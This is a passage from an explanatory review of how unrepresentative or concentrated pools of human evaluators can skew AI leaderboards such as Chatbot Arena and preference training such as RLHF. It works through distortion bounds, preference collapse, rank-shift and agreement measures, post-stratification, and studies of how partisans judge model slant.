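D = (t/2) × (1 + e^(−t))/(1 − e^(−t))

even with unlimited users. Borda's distortion is always greater than D when there are three or more options, but never more than D squared. For large t it is at least about t, or twice D. Maximal lotteries, a rule that may choose among options by chance, achieves D exactly. The formulas give these values:

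| t | Chance of picking an option worth 1 over one worth 0 | Best possible guarantee (D) | Upper bound for Borda (D²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

The lower limit comes from a population whose pooled votes split evenly between any two options. In this example, t = 5 and the list of options is long. A fifth of users get utility 1 from option a and nothing from any other. The remaining users get nothing from a and 0.1 from each of the others. The minority votes for a more than 99% of the time, while the majority, which hardly cares, votes against it only 62% of the time. Overall, every option wins half its comparisons, so nothing in the data distinguishes a from the rest, even though a gives users an average utility of 0.20 and the others give 0.08. A rule that has to guess will usually miss a, leaving users with about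 two fifths of the utility they could have had.

Gölz and colleagues apply their results to Chatbot Arena, where the top model could be about t times less useful to the average user than another model on the list. The loss could be unlimited, they add, if the platform shows some pairs more often than others, and they worry that Arena favours new and highly ranked models when it chooses pairs. Arena's weighting of votes should remove much of that concern.

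Training can do worse than a leaderboard because the penalty for drifting from the starting model may prevent the model from giving the best answer. RLHF then has to choose among the remaining answers, whose scores may depend mostly on how often people preferred them to an answer the model can hardly ever give. Gölz and colleagues show that RLHF's distortion can grow exponentially with t under this restriction.

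These are worst cases, so they don't show how large the typical loss is. The model also assumes that all users are equally reliable and that their utilities share a common scale. The second assumption is hard to defend on contested questions, because it requires a way to compare one person's satisfaction at seeing her view of abortion stated well with another person's distress at reading it.

A model can achieve the best possible average utility and still give one group nothing. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, consider two equally large groups and two answers, each worth 1 to one group and 0 to the other. A model that always gives the first answer achieves an average of one half. No other fixed choice does better, so there is no distortion, but half the users get no benefit. Brodkey and colleagues stress that a guarantee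 for the whole population doesn't extend to groups within it. They also measured losses using people's ratings of four coffees. Under a training method with the best possible guarantee for the population, the worst-served group had an average distortion of 1.28, meaning the best fixed policy for that group would have given it 28% more utility. This loss is modest, but people seldom feel as strongly about coffee as they do about politics.

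### How training exaggerates a narrow lead

A leaderboard at least shows when a result is close. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) considers a case where 51% of evaluators prefer one answer and 49% prefer another. An accurate reward model gives the more popular answer a slightly higher reward. If training simply maximises the reward, the best policy is to give that answer every time. Xiao and colleagues admit that this is almost trivial mathematically, but it means that 49% of evaluators have no effect on what the model writes.

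The usual penalty of strength β for drifting from the starting model reduces this effect but does not remove it. A 51–49 split corresponds to a reward gap of ln(51/49), or about 0.04, so training multiplies the odds of the majority's answer by exp(0.04/β). If the starting model gives both answers equally often, the trained model gives the majority's answer 51% of the time when β is 1, 60% when β is 0.1 and 98% when β is 0.01.

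The result also depends on how the starting model answers. If it gives the minority's answer 90% of the time before training and β is 1, it will still do so about 90% of the time afterwards. A strong penalty therefore preserves any bias the starting model had, while a weak one exaggerates the majority's lead. Xiao and colleagues call the extreme case, in which the minority's answer almost disappears, preference collapse. They emphasise that a perfect reward model wouldn't prevent it. In the example, the rewards reproduce the 51–49 split exactly, and the distortion comes entirely from how training uses them.

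To counter this, they replaced the usual penalty with a term that rewards variety, so that a model should give each answer about as often as the reward model implies people prefer it. The change reduced a measure of the gap between the two, where zero is a perfect match, from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama-2-7B and from 1.16 to 0.68 for OPT-1.3B. Both models are small and old, and the measure compares each model with its reward model, not with people.

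Matching the split isn't always desirable either. In the maths battles that Jung and colleagues checked, people picked the right answer over the wrong one only 74% of the time, so a model that matched those votes would be wrong about a quarter of the time. Matching makes more sense where no answer is correct. Even then, a model that takes one side of a dispute in 51% of conversations and the other side in 49% would often give people the answer they dislike. An answer that sets out both positions might serve them better.

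### The answers on offer

A ranking also depends on which answers evaluators see, because Borda averages an option's results over all its rivals. Gölz and colleagues note that copying an option many times has the same effect as showing it more often. Weighting the votes so that every pair counts equally doesn't correct for copying, since each copy counts as a separate option.

In the colour example, suppose we add three more shades of blue to the list, so similar that people choose among the blues at random. Red wins 40% of its comparisons with each of the four blues and all of its comparisons with green, for a total of 2.6. Each blue wins half its comparisons with each of the other three, 60% against red and 60% against green, for a total of 2.7. Blue now comes first, although nobody's opinion of red, green or blue has changed.

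Adding a near-copy of an option can even make a minority's favorite win. Suppose 55% of people prefer x to y, and the list also includes a slightly worse version of y. Everyone prefers y to the worse version, but those who prefer y to x also prefer the worse version to x. The win rates of y then add up to 1.45 (45% against x and 100% against the worse version), while those of x add up to 1.10 (55% against each), so y wins. A company could benefit from this by listing a weaker model alongside its flagship. One extra model would make little difference on a leaderboard with hundreds of models, but the effect could be substantial when developers compare only a handful of answers to each question.

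Nobody can vote for an answer that isn't offered. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism in Algorithmic Monoculture*, compared the answers of 21 models with the preferences of about 15,000 people in five countries, and found that the people varied considerably more than the models did. Suppose someone thinks a higher top rate of income tax would be unjust, and both answers she is shown politely summarise the arguments on each side. She can choose the clearer summary or the shorter one, but her vote can't express her view of the tax. Recruiting thousands more people who agree with her wouldn't help, since they would face the same two answers.

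## How skew is detected

A skewed ranking looks the same as a sound one, since both list models with scores and confidence intervals. An analyst has to examine the votes to find the skew, and what she can learn depends on what the platform recorded about the voters. A group distorts a win rate only if it has both excess influence and different preferences from other voters, and most available methods measure only one of these.

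### Separate rankings for each group

If the platform knows its evaluators' ages, countries or politics, the analyst can split the votes by group, rank the models within each group, and compare these disaggregated rankings with the overall one. Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026), in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, summarise the comparison as an average rank shift:

average rank shift = (1/M) × Σ |rank in the group − overall rank|

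where the sum runs over all M models. Suppose a pool ranks four models a, b, c, d. Group A, which cast most of the votes, has the same order, and group B has the reverse. Group A's shift is 0 and group B's is (3 + 1 + 1 + 3)/4, or 2.

The overall ranking includes each group's own votes, so a group that dominates it will have a small shift. A small shift for one group and large shifts for the others is therefore a warning sign. An ordinary majority would produce the same pattern, so the analyst still has to compare the group's share of the votes with its share of the target population.

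Rank shifts also arise by chance. HUMAINE, a project that Petrova and colleagues describe, asked 23,404 people in the US and UK to compare 28 models, and collected between 1,848 and 2,636 comparisons from each of 22 demographic groups. With 378 possible pairs of models, each group averaged only five to seven comparisons per pair. Two groups with identical tastes would produce somewhat different rankings from so little data, especially where several models have nearly equal scores. One check is to shuffle the group labels among the evaluators many times and see how often the random groups' rankings shift as much as the real groups' rankings.

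Researchers can group votes by some attributes without asking voters anything. In *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries*, Khalaf, Wang and colleagues (2026) split LMArena's votes into four groups by the language of the prompt. They then looked for a model's lowest win rate across all groups and opponents, which can be at most 50% because the opponents include the model itself.

They also show that a result can depend on the mix of groups. In their example, English and Spanish speakers both prefer model 1 to model 2, and model 2 to model 3, in 80% of comparisons. English speakers also prefer model 1 to model 3 in 80% of comparisons, but Spanish speakers prefer model 3 to model 1 at the same rate. Model 1 therefore beats both others only if English speakers cast more than half the votes. If they cast 45%, model 1 loses to model 3 and the three models form a cycle. An analyst who isn't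 sure of the right mix can recalculate the ranking for a range of plausible mixes and see whether the order changes.

### Estimating all the groups together

Separate rankings ignore whatever the groups have in common. Petrova and colleagues instead fit one hierarchical model to everybody's comparisons. Each AI model gets a global score, θ, and an adjustment, u, for every group of evaluators. When someone compares x and y, the advantage of x is

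η = (θ_x − θ_y) + α(u_x − u_y)

where u_x is the sum of x's adjustments for that person's age group, ethnicity and politics. The constant α is 1/√3, which keeps the three adjustments together on the same scale as a single one. The chances of the possible votes are

P(x wins) = e^η / Z

P(tie) = ν / Z

P(y wins) = e^(−η) / Z

Z is the sum of the three numerators, so the chances add up to 1. ν sets how often people choose a tie. If x and y are evenly matched and ν is 0.25, people choose a tie 11% of the time. When ν is zero, this is the Bradley–Terry formula, except that the scores are half as large.

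The fit treats the adjustments on each axis, such as age, as scattered around zero with a typical size τ, which it estimates from the data. This leads to partial pooling, a compromise between giving each group its own ranking and giving everyone the same one. In a simplified version, the fraction of a group's observed deviation that the estimate keeps is

τ² / (τ² + s²)

where s is the standard error of the deviation. Suppose τ is 0.2 and a group's votes put the Bradley–Terry gap between x and y 0.4 above the overall gap. If the group cast 1,600 votes on that pair, s is about 0.05 and the estimate keeps 94% of the deviation, or 0.38. If it cast only 25, s is about 0.4 and the estimate keeps 20%, or 0.08.

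Partial pooling stops the analyst from mistaking noise for disagreement, but it also makes a small group with unusual views look more ordinary than it is. Petrova and colleagues make the analysis even more cautious by assuming in advance that τ is small, about 0.08 on average, though enough data can override this assumption.

The last step, post-stratification, replaces the pool's mix of groups with the population's:

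population score of x = θ_x + α × Σ(w_g × u_x,g)

Here w_g is group g's share of the population, and the sum covers every group on all three axes. In the earlier example, A-users preferred X 70% of the time and B-users 30%, which gives gaps of +0.85 and −0.85. If each group is half the population, the gaps cancel and X's lead disappears, even though A-users cast 81.8% of the votes.

Averaging scores instead of votes can reverse a close result. Suppose 80% of people prefer X 62% of the time and the other 20% prefer it only 5% of the time. X wins 50.6% of the population's comparisons, but the average score gap is −0.20, which puts Y ahead with a predicted win rate of 55%. Averaging the scores gives more weight to a minority that votes consistently. Some people would welcome that on contested questions, but it is a choice about whose preferences count for more.

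Post-stratification also needs reliable population shares. The US and UK censuses don't record party affiliation, so the political shares have to come from another source. The method also corrects only for differences between the recorded groups. If the over-55s who join an online research panel are unusually keen on technology, weighting their answers to match the over-55 share of the population doesn't correct for that.

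### Agreement within and between groups

Groups can also disagree about individual answers. Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues (2023), in *GRASP*, studied 350 chatbot conversations that 104 people in the US had each labelled for safety. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / expected disagreement)

Observed disagreement is how often two raters give the same item different labels. Expected disagreement is how often they would disagree if each person's labels were shuffled randomly among the items. Alpha is 1 for perfect agreement and around 0 for agreement no better than chance. If raters disagree 20% of the time and would disagree 50% of the time by chance, alpha is 0.6. But if 90% of all labels are "safe", chance disagreement is only 18%, so the same 20% observed disagreement gives an alpha slightly below zero.

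A related measure, the group association index, divides the agreement within a group by the group's agreement with outsiders. White men had an alpha of 0.218 among themselves and 0.173 with everyone else, for an index of 1.26. For Asian women, the corresponding alphas were 0.073 and 0.134, for an index of 0.54. A value below 1 means that members agree more with outsiders than with each other, so the label probably covers people with quite different views.

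Prabhakaran and colleagues tested whether an index could be due to chance by shuffling the demographic profiles among the raters, keeping each person's labels together, and recalculating the index many times. Common tests treat every label as independent, which would greatly overstate the evidence when one person supplies 350 labels.

The index can be misleading when agreement is low everywhere. In a second dataset, people around the world rated social media posts for offensiveness. The highest index was 2.2, for raters over 50 from a region covering China and its cultural neighbours. These raters agreed little among themselves (0.137), but the index was high because they agreed even less with outsiders (0.061).

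These measures show that a group has distinctive views, but not how much it influences a ranking, because they don't depend on how many votes each group cast. They also require different people to judge the same answers. On Arena, voters write their own prompts, so two voters rarely see the same pair of answers. A platform could show a small, varied panel the same set of answers. Prabhakaran and colleagues suggest using such a panel early in a project to find out which attributes matter, then recruiting evaluators accordingly.

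### Comparing a model's answers with a poll

Polls provide a reference point that doesn't depend on the evaluator pool. Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, gave language models 1,498 multiple-choice questions from surveys by the Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation. From the probability that a model assigned to each option, they built its distribution of answers and compared it with the answers of 60 demographic groups. Their representativeness score is

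R = average over questions of [1 − W/(N − 1)]

N is the number of options, excluding any option to refuse. W, the Wasserstein distance, is the least movement needed to turn one distribution into the other, where moving all the answers by one place counts as 1. The distance depends on the order of the options, so "a great deal" is closer to "a fair amount" than to "not at all".

Suppose a group's answers to a question with four options split 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%. To match a model that always picks the first option, 30% of the answers must move one place, 20% must move two and 10% must move three. W is therefore 0.3 + 0.4 + 0.3, or 1, and the score is 1 − 1/3, or 0.67. A model that always picks the second option scores 0.73, although fewer people in the group chose it. The score measures how closely a model reproduces the spread of opinion, so a model that always gives a group's most common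 answer can score rather badly.

No model can score 1 for every group, because groups disagree. If the score between two groups is 0.8, a model's scores for the two can't average more than 0.9. Santurkar and colleagues therefore present the score as a way to examine models, not as a target to maximise.

Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, applied the same idea to seven reward models. She converted the rewards for a question's options into probabilities by exponentiating and rescaling them, and used a different distance for options without a natural order. The size of the scores depended mostly on the reward model, but the ordering of the groups was fairly similar across models. On the Pew questions, the average rank correlation between pairs of reward models was 0.67, where 1 would mean identical orderings. It was 0.91 for income groups but only 0.30 for ethnic groups.

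The absolute scores probably vary partly because reward models use different scales. Two models can prefer the same answer but give it different probabilities: rewards of 1 and 0 become 73% and 27%, while rewards of 2 and 0 become 88% and 12%. Comparing how well a reward model matches two groups is probably more informative than either score alone.

This method detects skew in the finished model, which is what users encounter, but it can't show that the evaluators caused it. The original training text and the developers' instructions also shape the opinions a model expresses. Comparing versions from before and after preference training narrows down the cause, provided the developer changed nothing else. The Pew questions cover only US opinion, and a model's multiple-choice answers may differ from what it says about the same subject in conversation.

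### The effective number of evaluators

When a platform knows nothing about its evaluators except which votes came from the same person, it can still measure unequal participation. If v is the number of votes each person cast, the effective number of evaluators is

(Σv)² / Σv²

One measure of skew is the square of the total number of votes divided by the sum of each person's squared vote count. If everyone votes equally often, it equals the number of people. If one person casts nearly all the votes, it is close to 1. If 60 A-users cast 30 votes each and 40 B-users cast 10 each, it is 2,200²/58,000, or about 83 out of 100. Survey statisticians use the same formula to work out how much information a weighted sample contains.

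The published figures on some training datasets are enough to calculate an upper limit on the effective number of contributors. In Anthropic's red-teaming project, 50 of the 324 workers made around 80% of the attempts. The effective number would be about 77 if those 50 all contributed equally and the other 274 did the same among themselves, and any unevenness within either group would lower it. For Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, roughly 20 people made 80% of the comparisons, so the limit is about 31, however many others supplied the rest.

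The effective number also shows how misleading a confidence interval can be. In the example, the interval of about 61% to 65% for X's win rate assumes that all 2,200 votes are independent. If each person always votes the same way, there are only 83 independent opinions, and the interval widens to about 52% to 73%. Actual voters will fall between these extremes. Even the wider interval excludes the population's true 50%, because it accounts only for chance and not for differences between the pool and the population.

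The effective number of voters measures how concentrated votes are among individuals, but it does not detect self-selection. A-users cast 81.8% of the votes in a pool with an effective number of 83 out of 100, and a pool of 100 A-users voting equally often would score a perfect 100. The measure also depends on identifiers that reliably tell people apart.

### Estimating disagreement from the votes alone

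Siththaranjan and colleagues developed distributional preference learning to measure the effect of hidden context without knowing what the context is. It gives each answer a range of scores instead of a single one. In one version, answer x has an average score μ_x and a spread σ_x, where a large spread means that people in different hidden contexts value the answer very differently. The chance that x beats y is

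Φ((μ_x − μ_y) / √(σ_x² + σ_y²))

where Φ(z) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below z. Training finds the averages and spreads that make the recorded votes least surprising.

Votes contain some information about spread because a divisive answer does unusually well against strong rivals and unusually badly against weak ones. The table compares how two answers, each with an average score of 0, do against rivals with average scores of −2 and +2, each with a spread of 1.

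| Answer | Beats the weak rival | Beats the strong rival |
|---|---|---|
| Middling answer, spread 1 | 92% | 8% |
| Divisive answer, spread 4 | 69% | 31% |

The overall effect of hidden context appears in a measure borrowed from regression:

r² = variance of μ / (variance of μ + average of σ²)

An r² of 1 means no detectable disagreement, and lower values mean more disagreement. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested this measure on Anthropic's comparisons. Workers had judged half of them for helpfulness and half for harmlessness. The r² was 0.89 for the helpfulness data, 0.77 for the harmlessness data, and 0.53 when the two were combined without labels to tell the model which criterion applied. A second version, which estimates the probability of each score on a fixed list, gave 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41 for the same three datasets. Both versions detected the mixture, but their figures differ so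 much that r² values can be meaningfully compared only within the same version.

The value of r² also depends on which answers people compared. If the answers become more alike in average quality while people disagree as much as before, the variance of μ shrinks and r² falls. A low r² for very similar models is therefore not a sign that their evaluators are unusually divided.

A large spread doesn't show who disagrees or why. Careless voting can produce the same pattern as principled disagreement. Because the method treats each vote separately, it can't distinguish Haghtalab and colleagues' polarised crowd from their mixed one. The method is better suited to flagging divisive answers for someone to read than to finding a dominant group.

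### Inferring blocs from voting patterns

Linking each person's votes makes it possible to look for blocs. A mixture model assumes that the pool contains a few types of voter, each with its own set of Bradley–Terry scores. The probability of one person's votes is

Σ(π_k × the product of her votes' probabilities under type k)

where π_k is the share of voters who belong to type k. The usual fitting procedure starts with a guess at each type's scores, calculates how likely each voter is to belong to each type, re-estimates the scores with those probabilities as weights, and repeats until the results settle.

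Suppose there are two equally common types of voter, one preferring X in 70% of comparisons with Y and the other in 30%. Someone who picks X once has a 70% chance of belonging to the first type, and someone who picks it eight times out of ten has a 99.4% chance. If everyone voted only once, a single type with no preference would fit the data equally well, so the method depends on repeated votes from the same people.

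A factor model places people on a scale instead of sorting them into types. In a simple version, the log-odds that voter v prefers x to y are

(s_x − s_y) + p_v(f_x − f_y)

Here s is an answer's general appeal, and f and p are the answer's and the voter's positions on the same hidden axis. If left-leaning and right-leaning voters consistently favor different answers, the fitted axis may turn out to be political. Community Notes, which adds users' corrections to posts on X, uses a model of this kind.

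The data don't include a label for the axis, so an analyst has to interpret it by reading the answers at each end, and somebody else might interpret them differently. It might, for example, separate people who like long answers from people who like short ones. The analyst also has to choose how many types or axes to allow. Adding more will always fit the existing votes at least as well, so she should test the model on votes that she left out of the fitting. Even then, she only learns a bloc's share of the pool, which may differ from its share of the population.

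Among Arena's larger releases, only the August 2024 log lets an analyst link a voter's votes across visits. Even in that log, only frequent voters would have cast enough votes for an analyst to classify them, but they also have the most influence.

### Deleting votes and refitting

Another approach is to look for a few votes on which the whole result depends. Researchers at MIT and IBM, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, examined 57,477 Chatbot Arena votes. Trying every possible set of deletions would take far too long, so they used an approximation:

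1. Fit the Bradley–Terry model to all the votes.
2. Choose two models with close scores and estimate how much each vote contributes to the gap between them.
3. Delete the votes that do most to keep the leader ahead, up to a fixed fraction of the data.
4. Refit the model exactly and check whether the order has changed.

Deleting two votes, or 0.003% of the total, swapped the top two models, both versions of GPT-4. In each vote, a GPT-4 version had lost to a much lower-ranked model. One voter had asked how to package Python code and the other wanted ideas for C++ projects to put on a CV. When Huang and colleagues showed the answers to GPT-5.1, it rated the losing answer clearly better both times. Tamara Broderick, the study's senior author, suggests in The Decoder's *Popular LLM ranking platforms are statistically fragile, new study warns* that such voters may have clicked by mistake or not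 paid attention.

The researchers confirmed the result for these data by refitting the ranking without the two votes. But that deletion was the worst case. When they deleted a random 1% of the votes, about 575 each time, the leader stayed first in 77 of 100 trials. With 0.1% deleted, it stayed first 97% of the time.

The narrow lead explains much of the fragility. After the researchers removed every battle involving the second-placed model, they had to delete 38 votes to change the leader, and 63 after removing the models ranked second to fifth. On MT-bench, a set of 80 carefully designed questions with expert judges, they had to delete 92 of 3,355 votes, or 2.7%.

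This fragility doesn't show that a group dominated the ranking. A pool that perfectly represented the population would be equally fragile if two models were almost tied. The same method changed the top team in a dataset of 109,892 professional basketball games by deleting 17 of them, and basketball results don't come from voters.

A dominated ranking can also be very stable. In the example with A-users and B-users, X beats Y by 1,380 votes to 820, so reversing the result would require deleting 561 votes, more than a quarter of the total. This large lead makes the ranking look robust, but it comes from the pool's bias, since the population has no preference between the two models.

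A deletion test can be more informative about dominance if it removes people instead of votes. An analyst could remove the most active 1% of voters and see whether the ranking changes, or remove one inferred bloc at a time. This again requires knowing which votes came from the same person. A negative result from the original method isn't conclusive. Huang and colleagues warn that because the method estimates each vote's effect separately, it can miss sets of votes that matter only in combination.

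### Small groups, overlapping groups and missing attributes

The groups most likely to lose out are often the hardest to measure. The chatbot safety study had only nine white men and nine Asian women, so their agreement scores may reflect those individuals more than the groups. It had only two white millennials, so Prabhakaran and colleagues left combinations of age and ethnicity out of the analysis. In their larger dataset, 41 of 4,309 raters gave their gender as something other than man or woman. Those 41 had the second-highest association index, but each post had only about 24 raters, so few of them can have rated the same posts.

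Combining small groups gives larger samples but can hide real differences. White raters as a whole had an association index of 0.91, which was not statistically significant, but the indices for white men (1.26) and white women (0.75) both were. Adding a separate adjustment for each attribute, as HUMAINE does, doesn't solve this problem. Suppose young Democrats and old Republicans prefer X 70% of the time, while old Democrats and young Republicans prefer it 30% of the time. If the four groups are equally large, each age group and each party splits evenly, so every adjustment is zero and the model detects no disagreement. Adjusting separately for each combination of attributes would reveal the disagreement, but would also divide the data into much smaller groups.

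The more groups an analyst tests, the more false alarms she will get. Prabhakaran and colleagues tested 20 groups on three measures in the safety data, for a total of 60 tests. Their test counts only the side on which a result falls, so a group with no real difference has about a one in ten chance of passing the 5% threshold. About six results should pass by luck. Seventeen passed, which suggests that some of the differences are real, but only two survived a correction for the number of tests. Choosing the groups before looking at the results would reduce the problem, as would checking any surprising difference on new data.

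Researchers can't statistically correct for an attribute that nobody recorded, or one they can't link to the judgements, as with the survey of Anthropic's red-teaming workers. HUMAINE's adjustments cover age, ethnicity and politics but not education or income, so an apparent effect of age could partly reflect some other difference between younger and older participants. When a participant's politics are missing, the HUMAINE model sets their political adjustment to zero, as if their tastes were average on that axis, but people who prefer not to state their politics may differ from the average.

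## Whether groups of evaluators rank AI answers differently

A group that casts too many votes changes a ranking only if its members favour different models from everyone else. They may prefer different answers to the same question, as Democrats and Republicans might on gun control, or they may ask different questions, which different models answer best. When evaluators write their own questions, it is hard to tell which is happening.

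### Everyday conversations

Petrova and colleagues designed HUMAINE to compare groups of evaluators. They recruited people in the US and the UK through Prolific, which supplies paid participants for online research, and aimed for similar numbers in each of 22 groups. The groups were three age bands and four ethnic groups in each country, plus three political affiliations in the US and five in the UK. Each participant picked a topic and sent at least three messages, each of which went to two unnamed models at once. The participant then chose the better model, or declared a tie, on four specific qualities and overall.

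Age made the most difference. On average, a model's rank in an age group was 2.8 places away from its overall rank, compared with 1.5 places for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. If a group's ranking of the 28 models were unrelated to the overall ranking, the average difference would be about 9.3 places, so even the age groups largely agreed with the overall ranking.

Still, some groups disagreed about which model was best. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came first overall, with a 95.6% probability of being the best model, and older participants in both the US and the UK also ranked it first. But Americans aged 18 to 34 ranked Mistral's Magistral Medium first. British participants of that age ranked Magistral second, while the over-55s ranked it fifth in the US and tenth in the UK. A leaderboard based mainly on votes from young Americans could have had a different winner.

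Some of these shifts must be noise. Each model appeared in only about 130 to 190 comparisons per group, so its win rate has a standard error of about four percentage points. Petrova and colleagues found many of the lower-ranked models statistically indistinguishable, and an error that size could move one of them several places. Their hierarchical model reduces the noise but can't remove it. Because the groups were of similar size, the larger shifts between age groups probably reflect a real difference, but the shifts of 1.5 and 1.3 places could be mostly noise.

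The age difference may also come from what people asked. The most common subjects were health (12.9% of conversations), sport (8.8%), technology (8.1%), cooking (7.6%) and the creative arts (7.5%). If older people asked more about health and younger people more about technology, their rankings could differ even if they would have agreed about any particular answer. The over-55s also gave more ties on reasoning and task performance (39% of their judgements, compared with 32% for the youngest group). Petrova and colleagues suggest that younger users have clearer expectations of what a model should be able to do, but older users may have asked questions that most models answer equally well.

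The same problem arises with Arena's votes. When Khalaf and colleagues split them by the language of the prompt, Gemini 2.5 Pro was the strongest model overall but served some language groups much less well. A mixture that also included DeepSeek R1, Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Opus 4 did better for the worst-served group. The gap between groups may arise because speakers of different languages have different tastes, but it may also arise because a model writes some languages better than others.

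Democrats and Republicans may disagree severely on the few questions where politics comes up, even though HUMAINE found only a small average political shift. No political subject was among the five most common, so each must have made up less than 7.5% of conversations. If 5% of conversations were about politics, and the two groups differed by 40 percentage points in how often they preferred one model in those conversations but agreed everywhere else, their overall win rates for that model would differ by only 2 points.

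HUMAINE's participants also chose a tie in 65% of judgements about trust, ethics and safety, compared with 10% of overall judgements. Petrova and colleagues think ordinary conversations seldom reveal these qualities, and recommend studies that ask people to compare answers on sensitive topics. All three researchers work for Prolific, which benefits if developers conclude they need carefully recruited participants. The researchers have published the dataset, so others can check the results.

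### The same political answers judged by both parties

Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall avoided the problem of differing questions by giving supporters of both parties the same answers to judge. According to Harrison's *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (2025), they put 30 political questions, on topics including transgender rights, school vouchers and birthright citizenship, to 24 models from eight companies. Respondents compared pairs of answers without knowing which models had written them, and judged their political slant. According to Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025), 10,007 Americans made 180,126 evaluations, or about 18 each.

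One question was whether the United States should keep the death penalty. A model from the Chinese company Alibaba argued for abolition on the grounds that human life is always valuable. It didn't mention victims' families or whether the death penalty deters crime, and respondents thought its answer leaned left. A Google model gave strong arguments for both sides and said that the states remain divided, and respondents saw its answer as more neutral.

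On 18 of the 30 questions, both Democrats and Republicans saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning. Both ranked xAI's models second for left-leaning slant, even though the company's owner, Elon Musk, promotes them as unbiased. The parties differed mainly in degree. Harrison reports that Republicans saw a stronger slant and found it in the models of all eight companies, while Democrats found a slant in those of seven.

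Across all respondents, the average ratings of Google's and DeepSeek's models were statistically indistinguishable from neutral. But if Democrats saw a slant in the models of seven of the eight companies, they must have seen one in Google's, DeepSeek's or both. They may have thought those answers leaned right, though Harrison's article doesn't give the direction. If so, the two parties' judgements would partly cancel out, and a neutral average could hide their disagreement.

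People can also perceive a slant without disliking it, and a leaderboard records only which answer they prefer. The best evidence on preferences comes from a later round of the same research, which covered the major models released by late summer 2025. Hall's essay *AI's Political Architecture* reports that Republicans and Democrats each rated answers slanted toward their own party more highly than the other groups did. But Republicans, Democrats and independents all rated answers without a slant much higher than slanted ones.

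That result is encouraging but may be partly circular. People may call an answer neutral because they agree with it, so a Democrat and a Republican who both say they prefer neutral answers might prefer different answers. An experiment in the original study offers stronger evidence because the researchers changed the answers. When they instructed the models to be neutral, respondents found the new answers less slanted and better. Polarization Research Lab reports that the instruction reduced perceived slant most among Republicans.

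If both parties do prefer neutral answers, a pool with too many Democrats will distort some comparisons much more than others. Suppose Democrats cast 65% of the votes and Republicans cast 35%, but each party makes up half the target population. Suppose also that Democrats choose a left-leaning answer over a neutral one 40% of the time, and Republicans do so 30% of the time. The left-leaning answer then wins 36.5% of the pool's votes when it should win 35%, an error of only 1.5 points. If Democrats choose a left-leaning answer over a right-leaning one 70% of the time, and Republicans do so 30% of the time, the left-leaning answer wins 56% of the pool's votes even though the target population is evenly split.

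How slanted the answers are depends partly on how the models are asked. *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*, from The Decoder, covers a Washington Post test of six newer chatbots. GPT-5.5 gave the most skewed answers, while Gemini 3.1 Pro presented both sides 93% of the time. *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left-wing bias?*, a response on the forum LessWrong, notes that the Post limited answers to 30 words. Without the limit, ChatGPT gave only left-leaning arguments in 62% of its answers, and without any of the Post's standing instructions, it did so in 34%. Two evaluation projects could therefore find very different amounts of political disagreement among the same people if one gave them more one-sided answers to judge.

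Westwood, Grimmer and Hall studied only Americans, so their research can't show how people elsewhere would judge the same answers. It also mostly compares supporters of two parties. Hall discloses that he advises Meta and the investment firm a16z crypto on matters he describes as unrelated.

### How far people want a model to share their values

Before they talked to any models, the 1,500 participants in the PRISM project rated how important various qualities were in a model's answers, on a scale from 0 to 100. Kirk and colleagues found that participants broadly agreed that answers should be factual, fluent and helpful, with average ratings between 86 and 89 and standard deviations of 14 to 16.

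People agreed much less about whether a model should reflect the user's own values. Their ratings averaged 54, with a standard deviation of 26, and roughly followed a bell curve, so about two thirds must have fallen between 28 and 80. Two people who both oppose abortion might therefore vote differently on an answer about it, because one wants the model to agree with her and the other wants it to explain the debate.

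These survey answers are a poor guide to how people vote. After each conversation, participants rated how much each quality had mattered in their choice of model, and these ratings correlated only weakly with their survey answers. Kirk and colleagues suggest that the conversations, the models or the design of the task may have caused the mismatch. Someone who says that factual accuracy matters most may still choose the friendlier of two answers if she can't tell which is more accurate.

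PRISM collected far more material on contested questions than an ordinary leaderboard does. In late 2023, Kirk and colleagues asked each participant to have six conversations: two on any subject, two about their values, and two on something controversial in their community or country. The conversations about values and controversy made up 61% of the 8,011 collected. Participants wrote an opening message, up to four models replied, and participants rated each reply on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which Kirk and colleagues recorded as a score from 1 to 100.

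Unlike votes, these scores show how strongly someone prefers one answer to another. But people use such scales differently, as Kirk and colleagues acknowledge, so a group's average score reflects both what its members like and how generously they grade.

The kind of conversation significantly affected what people talked about. Some topics were also more common among certain groups, but every topic attracted people from varied backgrounds. This makes it somewhat less likely that differences between groups in other studies come only from their choice of topic. That remains possible, because even a modest difference in topics could change a close ranking.

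PRISM's models are now old. Kirk and colleagues also instructed them to answer in 50 words or fewer, to keep length from influencing the ratings or tiring participants. If short limits make models more one-sided, as the response to the Washington Post's test suggests, PRISM's participants may have had more to disagree about than people do in normal chatbot use. Participants also wrote their own messages, so differences between groups' scores could still reflect what they asked as well as their tastes.

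### Disputed prompts on Arena

Jung and colleagues looked for signs of this kind of disagreement in Arena's votes. They asked three language models to find the prompts about political or historical disputes among 2,895 in the history and geopolitics category, and to label whether each answer took a side. They accepted decisions that at least two models agreed on. This produced 1,158 prompts with 2,316 answers. Of the answers, 139 (6%) took a side and 22 (1%) were refusals.

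Only 6% of the answers took a side, yet Americans saw a left-leaning slant in nearly every model. Both can be true, because an answer can present several views and still favour one through its choice of arguments or their order. The 6% figure also relies on labels from language models, and Hall found that such models' ratings of political slant often differ from those of Americans. On the simpler question of whether an answer took a side, Jung and colleagues' models agreed fairly well with three human labellers (0.73, where 1 is perfect agreement).

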